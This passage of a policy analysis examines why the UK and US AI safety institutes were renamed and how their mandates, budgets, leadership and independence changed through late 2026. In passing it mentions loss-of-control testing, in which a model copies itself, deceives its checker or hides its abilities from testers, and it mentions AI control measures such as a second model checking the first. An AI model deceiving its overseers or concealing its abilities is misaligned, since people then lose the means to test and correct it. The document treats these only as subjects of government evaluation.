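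On a looser reading, a risk is demonstrable if testers can show the relevant ability in an experiment. This fits better with "may pose risks" and would cover much of the research on loss of control. Staff can test whether a model copies itself to another machine, deceives the person checking its work, or speeds up the development of more powerful AI. The 2024 exercises on Claude and o1 already included tests of AI development. But no experiment can show in advance that such abilities would add up to a system people cannot stop, so a skeptical official could call that final step speculation and decline to work on it.

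The backdoor task comes closest to the subject because it covers "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems, but Lutnick placed it under the use of adversaries' systems. It would not cover an American model that learned, without anyone planning it, to hide its abilities from testers. The center would have to treat that case as a national security risk under its general testing work.

The mandate allows work on loss of control but does not call for it. The goals and plans that Raimondo announced in 2024 did not name loss of control either, so this is a smaller change than it might seem. But her phrase "potential and emerging risks" encouraged staff to look at dangers that nobody could yet demonstrate, and Lutnick's phrase gives them a reason not to. In the UK, the institute's founding paper included loss of control, and Kyle raised it again after the renaming.

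### What the AI Action Plan added

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations for federal agencies. Seventeen of the recommended actions name CAISI in the text reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. One of these actions, on building and maintaining national security evaluations, appears twice, so 16 are distinct.

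| Area | Tasks | What the White House recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | 4 | Test frontier models for national security risks; examine adversaries' systems; check Chinese models for propaganda and censorship; keep national security evaluations up to date |
| Spreading evaluation methods | 2 | Help write guidelines for federal agencies; host meetings at least twice a year |
| Research | 2 | Join a program on interpretability, control and robustness; help run a hackathon to test AI systems |
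| Protecting AI and infrastructure | 3 | Help developers guard against spies and hackers; help set standards for high-security data centers; support a center for sharing threat information |
| Responding to incidents | 2 | Help add AI to the standards for incident response teams; advise agencies during cyber incidents |
| Intelligence | 2 | Help collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects; advise on an assurance standard for intelligence agencies |
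| Recruitment | 1 | Hire leading AI researchers, as other agencies should |

The center leads only three of these: testing frontier models for national security risks, examining adversaries' systems, and checking Chinese models for censorship. In most of the others, it supports or advises a larger agency. None of the 16 comes with a budget, and only the meetings have a timetable. Still, the plan made CAISI a regular partner in much of the government's work on AI security, a role Lutnick had only outlined.

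The White House also described the risks more broadly than Lutnick had. It listed cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and "novel national security risks in the near future", and it wanted the government to understand these risks "as they emerge". This wording is close to the language of 2024 and weakens the case for reading "demonstrable" strictly. The White House argued for testing American models on the grounds that they give a preview of what adversaries will have later.

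The research program matters most for loss of control. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the military, was to lead it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as partners. The program covered interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail), and "AI control systems". The White House did not define the last term, but AI safety researchers usually use "AI control" to mean measures that prevent a model from doing damage even if it tries to, such as having a second model check its actions.

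If officials meant the same thing, this is research on loss of control, although they justified it differently. In the plan, they argued that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes its behavior hard to predict and the model hard to use in defense. Military users who need reliable systems may want many of the same experiments as researchers who worry about loss of control. But CAISI had only a supporting role in this work, and the White House did not list loss of control among the risks that CAISI should lead on evaluating.

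The censorship task fits poorly with the complaint in Lutnick's statement. CAISI was to research how far Chinese frontier models follow "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish evaluations where appropriate. In the same group of recommendations, the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations that use AI. The center no longer had a mandate for individual rights, but it was now to study political slant in the models of a single country. In the UK, by contrast, Kyle had told the institute not to work on freedom of speech.

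The White House also recommended supporting the science of measuring AI, which is close to the first goal of the 2024 vision. It gave that work to NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies, without naming CAISI.

### The second renaming

The center was called CAISI for little more than a year. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He signed it after meeting technology executives (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order covers agencies' communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*,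 2026). It also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026), which put the deadline at the end of November.

US government documents now use "super intelligence" to mean what "artificial intelligence" meant before. The term usually means something very different. Jason Blazakis, in the Talking Points Memo opinion article *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), describes superintelligence as machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field. He also quotes Trump, who called SI the "more accurate term". *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. Officials have adopted it anyway. When a reporter asked in November whether an AI-related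 fault might have grounded the country's flights, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, first corrected the wording: "We call it 'SI' around here". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking.

NIST edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after the order. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) between then and 24 November, when it used the new name to ask for comments on draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from a model's help.

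Simply swapping words would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The actual name puts innovation before standards and adds "Advancing", perhaps only to keep the acronym close to the old one. The new name gives little reason to infer a change of policy, because the center's tasks hardly changed.

The center's main web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, currently lists the same six tasks in the same order and almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center still makes voluntary agreements, leads unclassified evaluations and guards against foreign regulation. It also still focuses on "demonstrable risks", for which the page gives the same three examples but still does not provide a definition.

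The only other edit to the tasks concerns who the center works with at NIST. In 2025 Lutnick told CAISI to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own AI programs, on voluntary and international standards. The page now has "NIST staff" in both places. The change may give the center more freedom to choose its partners within the agency, or it may only tidy the wording. NIST does not date the edit, so it could have come before the new name.

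The page omits Lutnick's remark about censorship and the Action Plan's program on interpretability and control, so a reader who relied on it alone would not learn that the White House had ever brought the center into research on controlling AI. The center's duty to evaluate "SI capabilities" is the same as its 2025 duty to evaluate AI capabilities, and it applies just as well to a modest open-weight model. But the new term could mislead the reader in the other direction by suggesting that the center monitors machines that surpass humans, which is what many people who worry about loss of control have in mind.

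## Why did both governments drop the word "safety"?

Neither government has published a paper explaining why it dropped the word "safety". Kyle and Lutnick each gave a few sentences of justification when they announced the new names, and commentators suggested other motives. Four explanations are worth testing: the Trump administration disliked the word; Britain was following Washington or seeking economic growth; the new names described the work better; or a new label would protect the institutes from hostile politicians. More than one may be true, and they don't fit the two countries equally well.

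### Hostility to "safety" in Washington

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office through an order called "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (law firm Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025) called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The repeal did not abolish the US institute, as Fortune (2025) pointed out in February, and the institute kept its name for four and a half months after the repeal.

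The administration also left the institute out of the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reports, citing two people close to the plans and a third source, that officials had cancelled the institute's trips. The administration also cancelled plans for other Commerce officials and for the Homeland Security Department to attend, while two White House science officials, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan, stayed in the delegation. The exclusion may have been a snub, but a White House that wanted its own people to speak on AI would have made the same choice regardless of its view of the institute.

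Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, and his speech is the clearest evidence of hostility to the word "safety". In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said his subject was "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which he dismissed as the theme of an earlier conference. He also said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a line the Spectator put above its transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. But The Daily Signal also quoted him as saying he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window".

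Vance was using "safety" partly to mean online safety, or rules about what people may post and read, and much of what he attacked had little to do with testing models for dangerous abilities. He complained about the European Union's Digital Services Act and its rules on taking down content. He argued that stopping a predator from reaching a child online was very different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. He also promised that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship".

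This helps explain why Lutnick complained in June about past "censorship and regulations", even though the US institute had never policed speech. The closest of its founding tasks was work on authenticating AI-generated content. But if officials understood "safety" as Vance did, they would have associated an AI Safety Institute with censorship too. That link is an inference, since Lutnick did not say whose censorship he meant.

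Lutnick gave a milder reason at an event in Washington on the day of the announcement, saying he wanted the center to be "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were already voluntary, so this explains the word "standards" better than the loss of "safety". The Commerce Department did not immediately reply when CIO Dive asked how the old and new bodies differed.

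Two pieces of evidence complicate the political explanation. First, Axios reported a draft name, the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, five days before Lutnick's announcement. Officials would hardly have planned to keep "safety" in late May if the White House had decided in January to drop it. Second, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, proposed a bill in late 2024 to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. So at least one Republican wanted a name without "safety" before Trump took office and before Vance spoke in Paris.

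Later events fit the political explanation. In January 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, celebrated the safety institute's replacement in front of lawmakers, Roll Call (2026) reported. In late May 2026 NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of the industry consortium it had formed around the institute. NIST wrote that the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", with a focus on innovation and adoption, and The National (2026) reported that the agency tied the change to Trump's AI Action Plan. This is the closest the US government has come to giving an official written reason for dropping the word, although it concerns a different body. The consortium's name changed almost a year after Lutnick's announcement, which does not suggest urgency about removing the word.

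### Did the new US name mark a change of priorities?

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) gave the fullest critical reading in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. They saw a move from a vision of AI governance built on public accountability and reducing long-term risks to one that puts speed and competitiveness first. They linked this move to a March 2025 proposal from OpenAI to the White House to "reimagine" the institute as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies.

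Lutnick made the center industry's "primary point of contact". OpenAI may have reinforced that idea, but it was not the source, because Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had already given the institute almost exactly that role.

Carvão and colleagues also analysed the 10,068 public comments on the planned AI Action Plan. They classed 41% of the submissions from large technology companies as favouring acceleration, while close to 94% of those from civil society stressed safety, responsible AI or the public interest. This supports their complaint that the administration ignored much of the feedback. It is weak evidence of why the administration dropped the word "safety", since the comments were about national AI policy as a whole and the name of one small office was a side issue.

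Their broader point is right, since Lutnick clearly changed the center's priorities when he dropped the science of safety as a goal and added the defence of American companies against foreign regulation. But their summary of what the administration wanted, "speed, streamlined approvals, and limited regulatory drag", leaves out testing. Three weeks after their article appeared, the White House asked the center in the Action Plan to test frontier models for national security risks. Carvão had given a more measured account the day after Lutnick's announcement, writing that the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation" and that the administration was still committed to AI standards.

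Americans for Responsible Innovation, by contrast, had welcomed the change as continuity. In the statement that MacKenzie published, its president, Brad Carson, attributed that continuity to support from both parties, industry and the public. The group also pointed out that NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI had begun under the first Trump administration. It was lobbying for the center to have enough resources and authority, so it had good reason to stress what both parties could support. Continuity in the testing doesn't rule out a political motive for the new name, since an administration can dislike the word "safety" and still want the testing done.

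### The two refusals to sign in Paris

The case that Britain followed Washington starts with the Paris summit. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and the UK did not. That refusal may be evidence of Britain's motive whether or not it conflicts with earlier summit pledges.

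The Law Gazette reported that the US gave no official reason. Commentators therefore relied on Vance's speech. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), for example, quotes his remarks on excessive regulation and ideological bias.

The British government said that it agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed because the signatories had not provided enough "practical clarity" on global governance or addressed "harder questions" about national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) quotes a Downing Street spokesman as saying that the declaration did not match British policy on "opportunity and security", and that "This isn't about the US." It also mentions reports that American officials disliked the references to "sustainable and inclusive" AI. In July a culture minister, Twycross (2025), repeated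 the explanation about governance and security almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The letter shows that the government kept to its explanation, but adds no new evidence for it.

The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons for refusing to sign the statement. Vance objected to too much regulation, while British officials wanted more precision about governance and more on security. The British complaint fits Kyle's choice of the word "security" three days later, but it was vague. Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with, and ministers have never named a sentence they wanted to change.

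Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability. Signing the sustainability agreement is some evidence that the government wasn't avoiding the word "sustainable" to please Trump. But few people noticed that agreement, while US officials and the press were watching the main declaration.

Reactions in Britain to the refusal were mixed. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought it risked the country's "hard-won credibility" on trustworthy AI. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed it, partly because British firms could still work closely with American partners.

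### Was Britain following Washington?

Most of those who thought the UK was following the US inferred it from the sequence of events. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, thought the institute's new mission looked like part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* treated the UK's refusal to sign the Paris AI summit declaration as the first sign of the change. The philosopher John Tasioulas, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, attributed the refusal to both strategic alignment with the US and an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons suspected the renaming was more a signal to markets and trading partners than a major shift in policy.

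Britain had a reason to want good relations with the United States. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately.

The best evidence from inside the government concerns a delayed AI bill rather than the renaming. Ministers had promised a law that would turn AI companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that anonymous sources in the governing Labour Party told the Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. The sources are not reported to have mentioned the institute's name. Onwurah said that her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the delay was a response to criticism by Vance and Elon Musk. Kyle's department replied only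 that it was refining its proposals and still meant to legislate. If the sources were right, ministers were adjusting AI policy to suit Washington in the same month that Kyle renamed the institute.

Kyle spoke in Munich three days after Vance spoke in Paris, but the timing is weaker evidence than it seems that Vance's speech prompted the renaming. Kyle also announced a joint team with the Home Office, and his department had an agreement with Anthropic ready, along with a quotation from its chief executive. Officials could hardly have arranged all that in three days, although they could have chosen the word "security" late, and they had known the new administration's views on AI since January. The refusal to sign the Paris declaration and the renaming were most likely both part of a policy already under way.

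Kyle's statement that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech is a more telling clue. Bias had been part of its work, but freedom of speech never had, so there was little need to rule it out. Kyle went further in Munich, saying of the institute's scientists, "They are not politicians – nor should they be." The disclaimer makes most sense as a reply to Vance, who three days earlier had accused European governments in general of policing speech. Kyle may also have had a domestic audience in mind, since Britain has its own arguments about online speech. Still, this is the one passage in the British texts that is hard to explain unless the government was considering Washington's reaction.

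Other parts of the speech suggest that if Kyle was aligning himself with Washington, he did so more in his vocabulary than in his view of the risks. He called the loss of control over advanced AI "catastrophic", which is close to the language Vance had mocked. He also told the institute to examine models from every country, including the US. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok", but he first published the article on the evening of 13 February, US time, before Kyle had spoken.

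### Growth and the Anthropic agreement

Kyle stated the growth motive himself. He called the changes "the logical next step" in "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy", and told the Munich audience that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He argued that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, that they will trust it only if someone has dealt with the risks, and that wider use will then bring growth. His department's press release also linked a "revitalised" institute to public confidence and uptake of AI.

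This is a coherent reason to keep a testing institute but a poor one to rename it, because "safety" would reassure customers at least as well as "security".

The agreement with Anthropic, announced in the same press release, concerned the use of AI in public services and scientific research. Sovereign AI, a separate unit in Kyle's department, had negotiated it. Meyer reported that it was not exclusive and that neither side had mentioned any financial terms. The announcement did not make the agreement conditional on the new name or on gentler tests. But the department was now seeking closer ties with a company whose models its institute examined, and it publicised both relationships at once.

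That combination worried Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She took the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. She warned that officials might give such systems "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" under "the banner of security" and so clear them before they were ready. She argued that evaluation for these uses had to be independent of industry partnerships.

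On the first point, she read more into the announcement than it contained. Kyle had asked the laboratory to help assess what frontier models could contribute to dangerous science, and said nothing about military deployment. The institute doesn't certify any system as safe, though a minister or a company could cite its tests as if it did. Her point about independence is harder to answer. The institute needs the companies' cooperation to see unreleased models, and ministers have one more reason to avoid a quarrel with them because they hope the agreement will bring growth.

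### Had the focus always been security?

Hogarth said the focus had been on security "from the start" and that the new name only made this clearer. Kyle told Parliament the same.

This view has considerable merit. The case for a government tester had rested on national security since 2023, and the institute's attention to bias had faded by October 2024. But Meyer pointed out that the previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had given the institute societal questions to study, and that it had invited grant applications on them. The invitation shows that these questions were part of the institute's job.

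A wish to clarify the institute's role also doesn't explain the timing. The institute had done much the same work under the old name for 15 months without any minister finding the name misleading. If Kyle had only wanted a more accurate name, he would not have needed to rule out a return to work on bias. Hogarth's account explains why "security" was an easy word to choose, but not why Kyle wanted a new name in February 2025.

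Lutnick presented the American change as a break with the past instead of using this defence, so it is odd that the testing work continued largely intact.

### A name to protect the institutes?

One possible explanation for that survival is that officials protected work they valued by giving up a word that annoyed powerful people. This is inference. No official or former employee has confirmed it on the record, and neither government has published a document that supports it.

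There is some circumstantial evidence that the US institute was renamed to protect it. Axios reported in May 2025 that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, and had been "changing its identity and purpose" while Republicans worked out their AI strategy. The draft press release gave it largely the same duties under a new name, which is consistent with either a protective renaming or an ordinary rebranding by a new administration.

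The theory fits Britain less well. Kyle was the minister responsible for the institute, and he boasted in Munich that it had the largest team of its kind in any government. If he was protecting it from anyone, it was from politicians in Washington, whose goodwill mattered because most of the companies that gave the institute access to their models were American. Protecting the institute in this way is hard to distinguish from aligning with Washington. Carson's comment on the British change, that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on", is somewhat similar to this theory, but he was expressing a hope and didn't claim to know Kyle's reasons.

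Whatever the motive for dropping the word "safety", the American center kept its support among Republicans. At the January 2026 hearing where Kratsios celebrated the end of the safety institute, Obernolte said he planned a bill to write its successor into law.

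## What happened to staff, money, leadership and independence?

By November 2026 the UK institute had at least 100 staff and about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. It also had a director, while the US center had lost two directors in four months and shared its acting head with the rest of NIST. Neither body had its own founding law or any power over AI companies. Much of the difference between them dates from 2023 and 2024, before the 2025 refocusing, and several later changes came from unrelated events in Washington and London.

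| | UK institute, end of 2024 | UK institute, November 2026 | US institute, end of 2024 | US center, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £100 million at launch, not an annual sum | About $80 million a year | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2024) | $10 million a year |
| Director | Oliver Ilott | Henry de Zoete | Elizabeth Kelly | Arvind Raman (acting) |
| Parent body | DSIT | Cabinet Office | NIST | NIST |
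| Founding law | None | None | None | None, though a House committee approved a bill in June |

### Staff and money

The UK government counted more than 30 technical staff at the institute by May 2024. Two years later, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reported a total workforce of roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave the latest official figure in October 2026, citing "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

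The last two numbers are hard to reconcile, because an institute with more than 100 technical experts would also need managers and officials. It may have grown over the summer, or Narayan may have counted loosely. Either way, the technical staff seem to have roughly tripled since May 2024, and at least some of that growth came after the renaming. When Adam Beaumont, interim director since autumn 2025, left in August 2026, the institute thanked him for guiding it through "rapid growth", according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

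The Star reports that the institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nonetheless counts recruitment among the institute's successes.

The American center is much smaller. Garance Burke called it "tiny" in an Associated Press report of 8 November 2026, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The report mentions departures but gives no headcount.

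Its budget is better documented. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Burke also gave $10 million a year and put it at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies about $80 million a year for the UK. The New York Times reported £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing for the UK institute but didn't specify a period. That would cover six years at $80 million a year, so the two figures are compatible if the larger one is a multi-year total. Some of the money goes to outside researchers, and the AI Security Institute lists more than £15 million in grant funding.

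This gap predates the refocusing. Britain launched its taskforce with £100 million in 2023, and Congress allowed the US institute up to $10 million in fiscal 2024. The US body's workload has grown since then, notably because of the unfunded tasks in the AI Action Plan, but its budget has stayed about the same. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

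By August 2026, even OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The center tests models by agreement and cannot penalise anyone, which makes the request less surprising.

### The American directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump returned to office and four months before Lutnick's announcement. She had worked in Biden's White House, and officials with that background often leave when the presidency changes party.

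Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. New federal employees have weaker job protection, and an institute barely a year old was bound to have many of them. Axios later reported that the institute narrowly escaped the cuts. The planned dismissals were part of cuts across the federal government, so they are poor evidence that anyone had singled out AI safety. But they came close to emptying the institute before it had a new name or mandate.

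In April 2026 the center hired a new director, Collin Burns. The White House pushed him out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration, according to a report in The Hill cited in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

A government has good reason to worry about a tester's links to a company whose models he will test. Britain faced a similar problem with Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, who sold his stake after he joined. He called the decision to sell "expensive". The New York Times estimated that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. The cases differ somewhat because Burns's link was a professional history, which cannot be sold. Still, the explanation in The Hill points more to Anthropic's quarrel with the government than to any fear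 that Burns would be too gentle with its models. If that explanation is right, the White House chose the head of a technical body partly by which companies it was on good terms with.

Chris Fall took over the center but resigned in July, three months after his selection. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation but gave no reason. The Hill reported that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST director Arvind Raman became the center's acting director while continuing to run the agency. According to Burke, the center still had no permanent leader in November.

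The center's standing in Washington was uncertain by then. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto "czar", had stepped down in March without a successor. PYMNTS, citing CNBC, reported that when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities, it did not name the center among the agencies developing the project. The omission is odd because software vulnerabilities are close to the center's main subject, although a body with about $10 million and no settled leader would have struggled to contribute much.

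These departures are hard to trace to the six tasks that Lutnick set in June 2025. Kelly left before he wrote them, and the two directors of 2026 left for reasons that were either specific to them or undisclosed. Burns's departure may be indirectly linked to the tasks, because the center's new duty to defend American companies abroad probably made its director's friendships in the industry matter more to politicians.

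### Informal reporting to the White House

The most serious recent claim about the center's independence comes from two unnamed former government officials, who told Burke that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two knew about the continuing discussions and wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. Burke did not identify the office. The White House did not answer her specific questions about the center, now called CAISSI, but replied with a general statement about American leadership in "SI".

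The center's formal position has not changed. It is still part of NIST, under a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. It was never insulated from politics, and Lutnick had already told it to work with the White House's science office on evaluations. A routine line of command that bypasses NIST would be new. Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders would find it hard to learn who had asked for what.

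Critics told Burke that the administration might politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Because the center has stopped publishing its assessments, outsiders could not tell whether a finding had been altered. The new arrangement probably did not cause the center to stop publishing, because members of Congress were already asking about the missing assessments in August, and Burke described the reporting request as recent in November.

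Others argued that closeness to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. The claim about prominence is plausible. A small office inside a standards agency is easy to overlook, as the Gold Eagle announcement suggests, and a warning about a dangerous model does little good if it reaches nobody who can act on it. The claim about funding is weaker because Congress sets the center's budget, and the White House can already ask for more while the center reports through NIST.

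The reporting arrangement would be worrying if the White House office approves test results or decides which companies' models to test, because either would undermine the reason for having a government tester. If the office only receives results early, it is using the center as governments have always said they would. Burke's sources described the arrangement in too little detail to show which of these it resembles.

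### The House bill

Congress has been considering a bill, Obernolte's H.R. 9363, that would establish the center in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, still within NIST. The idea predates the refocusing. In 2024 Obernolte proposed the name Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and a trace of it remains in a heading of the text that went before the committee in June 2026, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The last page of that text, a list of changes to tables of contents, still has "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

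The main duties would be to:

- evaluate and improve defences against jailbreaks, tampering with models, data leaks and similar attacks;
- make voluntary agreements with developers for tests of risks to national or economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- assess American and adversaries' AI systems, and look for security flaws and malign foreign activity;
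- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them;
- compare AI progress in the United States with progress in adversary countries.

Much of this repeats what Lutnick asked for, but the center could run classified tests as well as unclassified ones, and its scope would include nuclear risks. The text also omits the instruction to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation and refers only to supporting American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation. That would remove the conflict in the current mandate between testing American models and defending them abroad.

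The bill would also open a formal channel to the White House. The director would take part in any interagency process on AI policy convened by the president's office, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the science office. Compared with the arrangement Burke's sources described, this has the advantage of being public, and it lets the director decide when to send assessments. Publications would go through NIST's normal internal review, which offers some protection against political editing.

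The protection has limits. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the text sets no fixed term and no restriction on dismissal, so it would not have protected Burns. Under the text, the director "may" publish evaluations, so a future director could lawfully keep all of them private.

Companies would get stronger guarantees than the public. Staff would need a developer's consent to release information it had given them, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. If staff found a serious flaw in an unreleased model and the company declined to fix it, they could warn other federal agencies, but a state regulator could not use the information the company had shared to act against it. The argument for such a rule is that companies share more with a tester who cannot use the results against them. The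 drawback is that the government may know about a danger and be unable to use its best evidence. The center itself would have no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement power.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would have given the center more funding than the UK institute. He withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of 15 technical experts the center could hire outside normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice-president's.

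The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, Roll Call reported. Its chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money and promised to work on the figure. Obernolte spoke of settling the figure "when we finally get this bill ready for some floor action", so a vote of the full House was still some way off. He was also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would combine the same provisions with pre-emption of many state AI laws. Pre-emption divides politicians far more than the center does, so combining the two could delay the provisions on the center.

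If the bill passed as the committee approved it, the center would exist in law for five years. During that time, a commerce secretary would at least be unable to abolish it by announcement.

### The UK institute moves to the Cabinet Office

On 22 July 2026 the UK government broke up DSIT, the department that had created the institute. It divided DSIT's functions among other departments, according to the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector moved with it.

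The same fact sheet announced a new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its job is to drive the government's overall AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" for growth and public services. It is not a successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, despite the similar name. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Patrick Vallance as the taskforce's chair. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ilott, the institute's founding director, leads it.

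The institute had to move because DSIT disappeared when the prime minister rearranged much of Whitehall, including local growth policy, digital identity and the pensions service for civil servants. The move had little to do with the institute's new name or its work on security. Ministers could have put it in the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but they chose the Cabinet Office. Its place there beside the prime minister's own AI staff suggests that they regarded it as important.

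As in Washington, the UK institute now sits closer to the head of government and to people whose job is to promote AI. In London the arrangement is formal and public. It is also less of a change, because DSIT too was responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing the institute. From August 2025 Ilott was DSIT's interim director general for AI, and his official profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists both "AI opportunities" and the institute among his responsibilities.

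There is some evidence that the institute has influence in its new position. On 29 November 2026 its leaders wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to warn him about the pace of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs, including their view that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who questioned him at the hearing, published the exchange (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

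The letter does not prove independence, because the warning suited Burnham's purpose. He said he had taken considerable advice before speaking, and he used the letter to introduce a policy he had been preparing for Britain's G20 presidency. A better test would be a public finding that embarrassed the government, for instance about an AI system ministers had just bought.

### New leaders in London

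The UK institute has changed leaders more often than one would expect from its budget or staff numbers, but with less disruption than in the United States.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Ilott becomes DSIT's interim director general for AI |
| August 2025 | Jade Leung becomes the prime minister's AI adviser and remains the institute's chief technology officer |
| September 2025 | Adam Beaumont becomes interim director |
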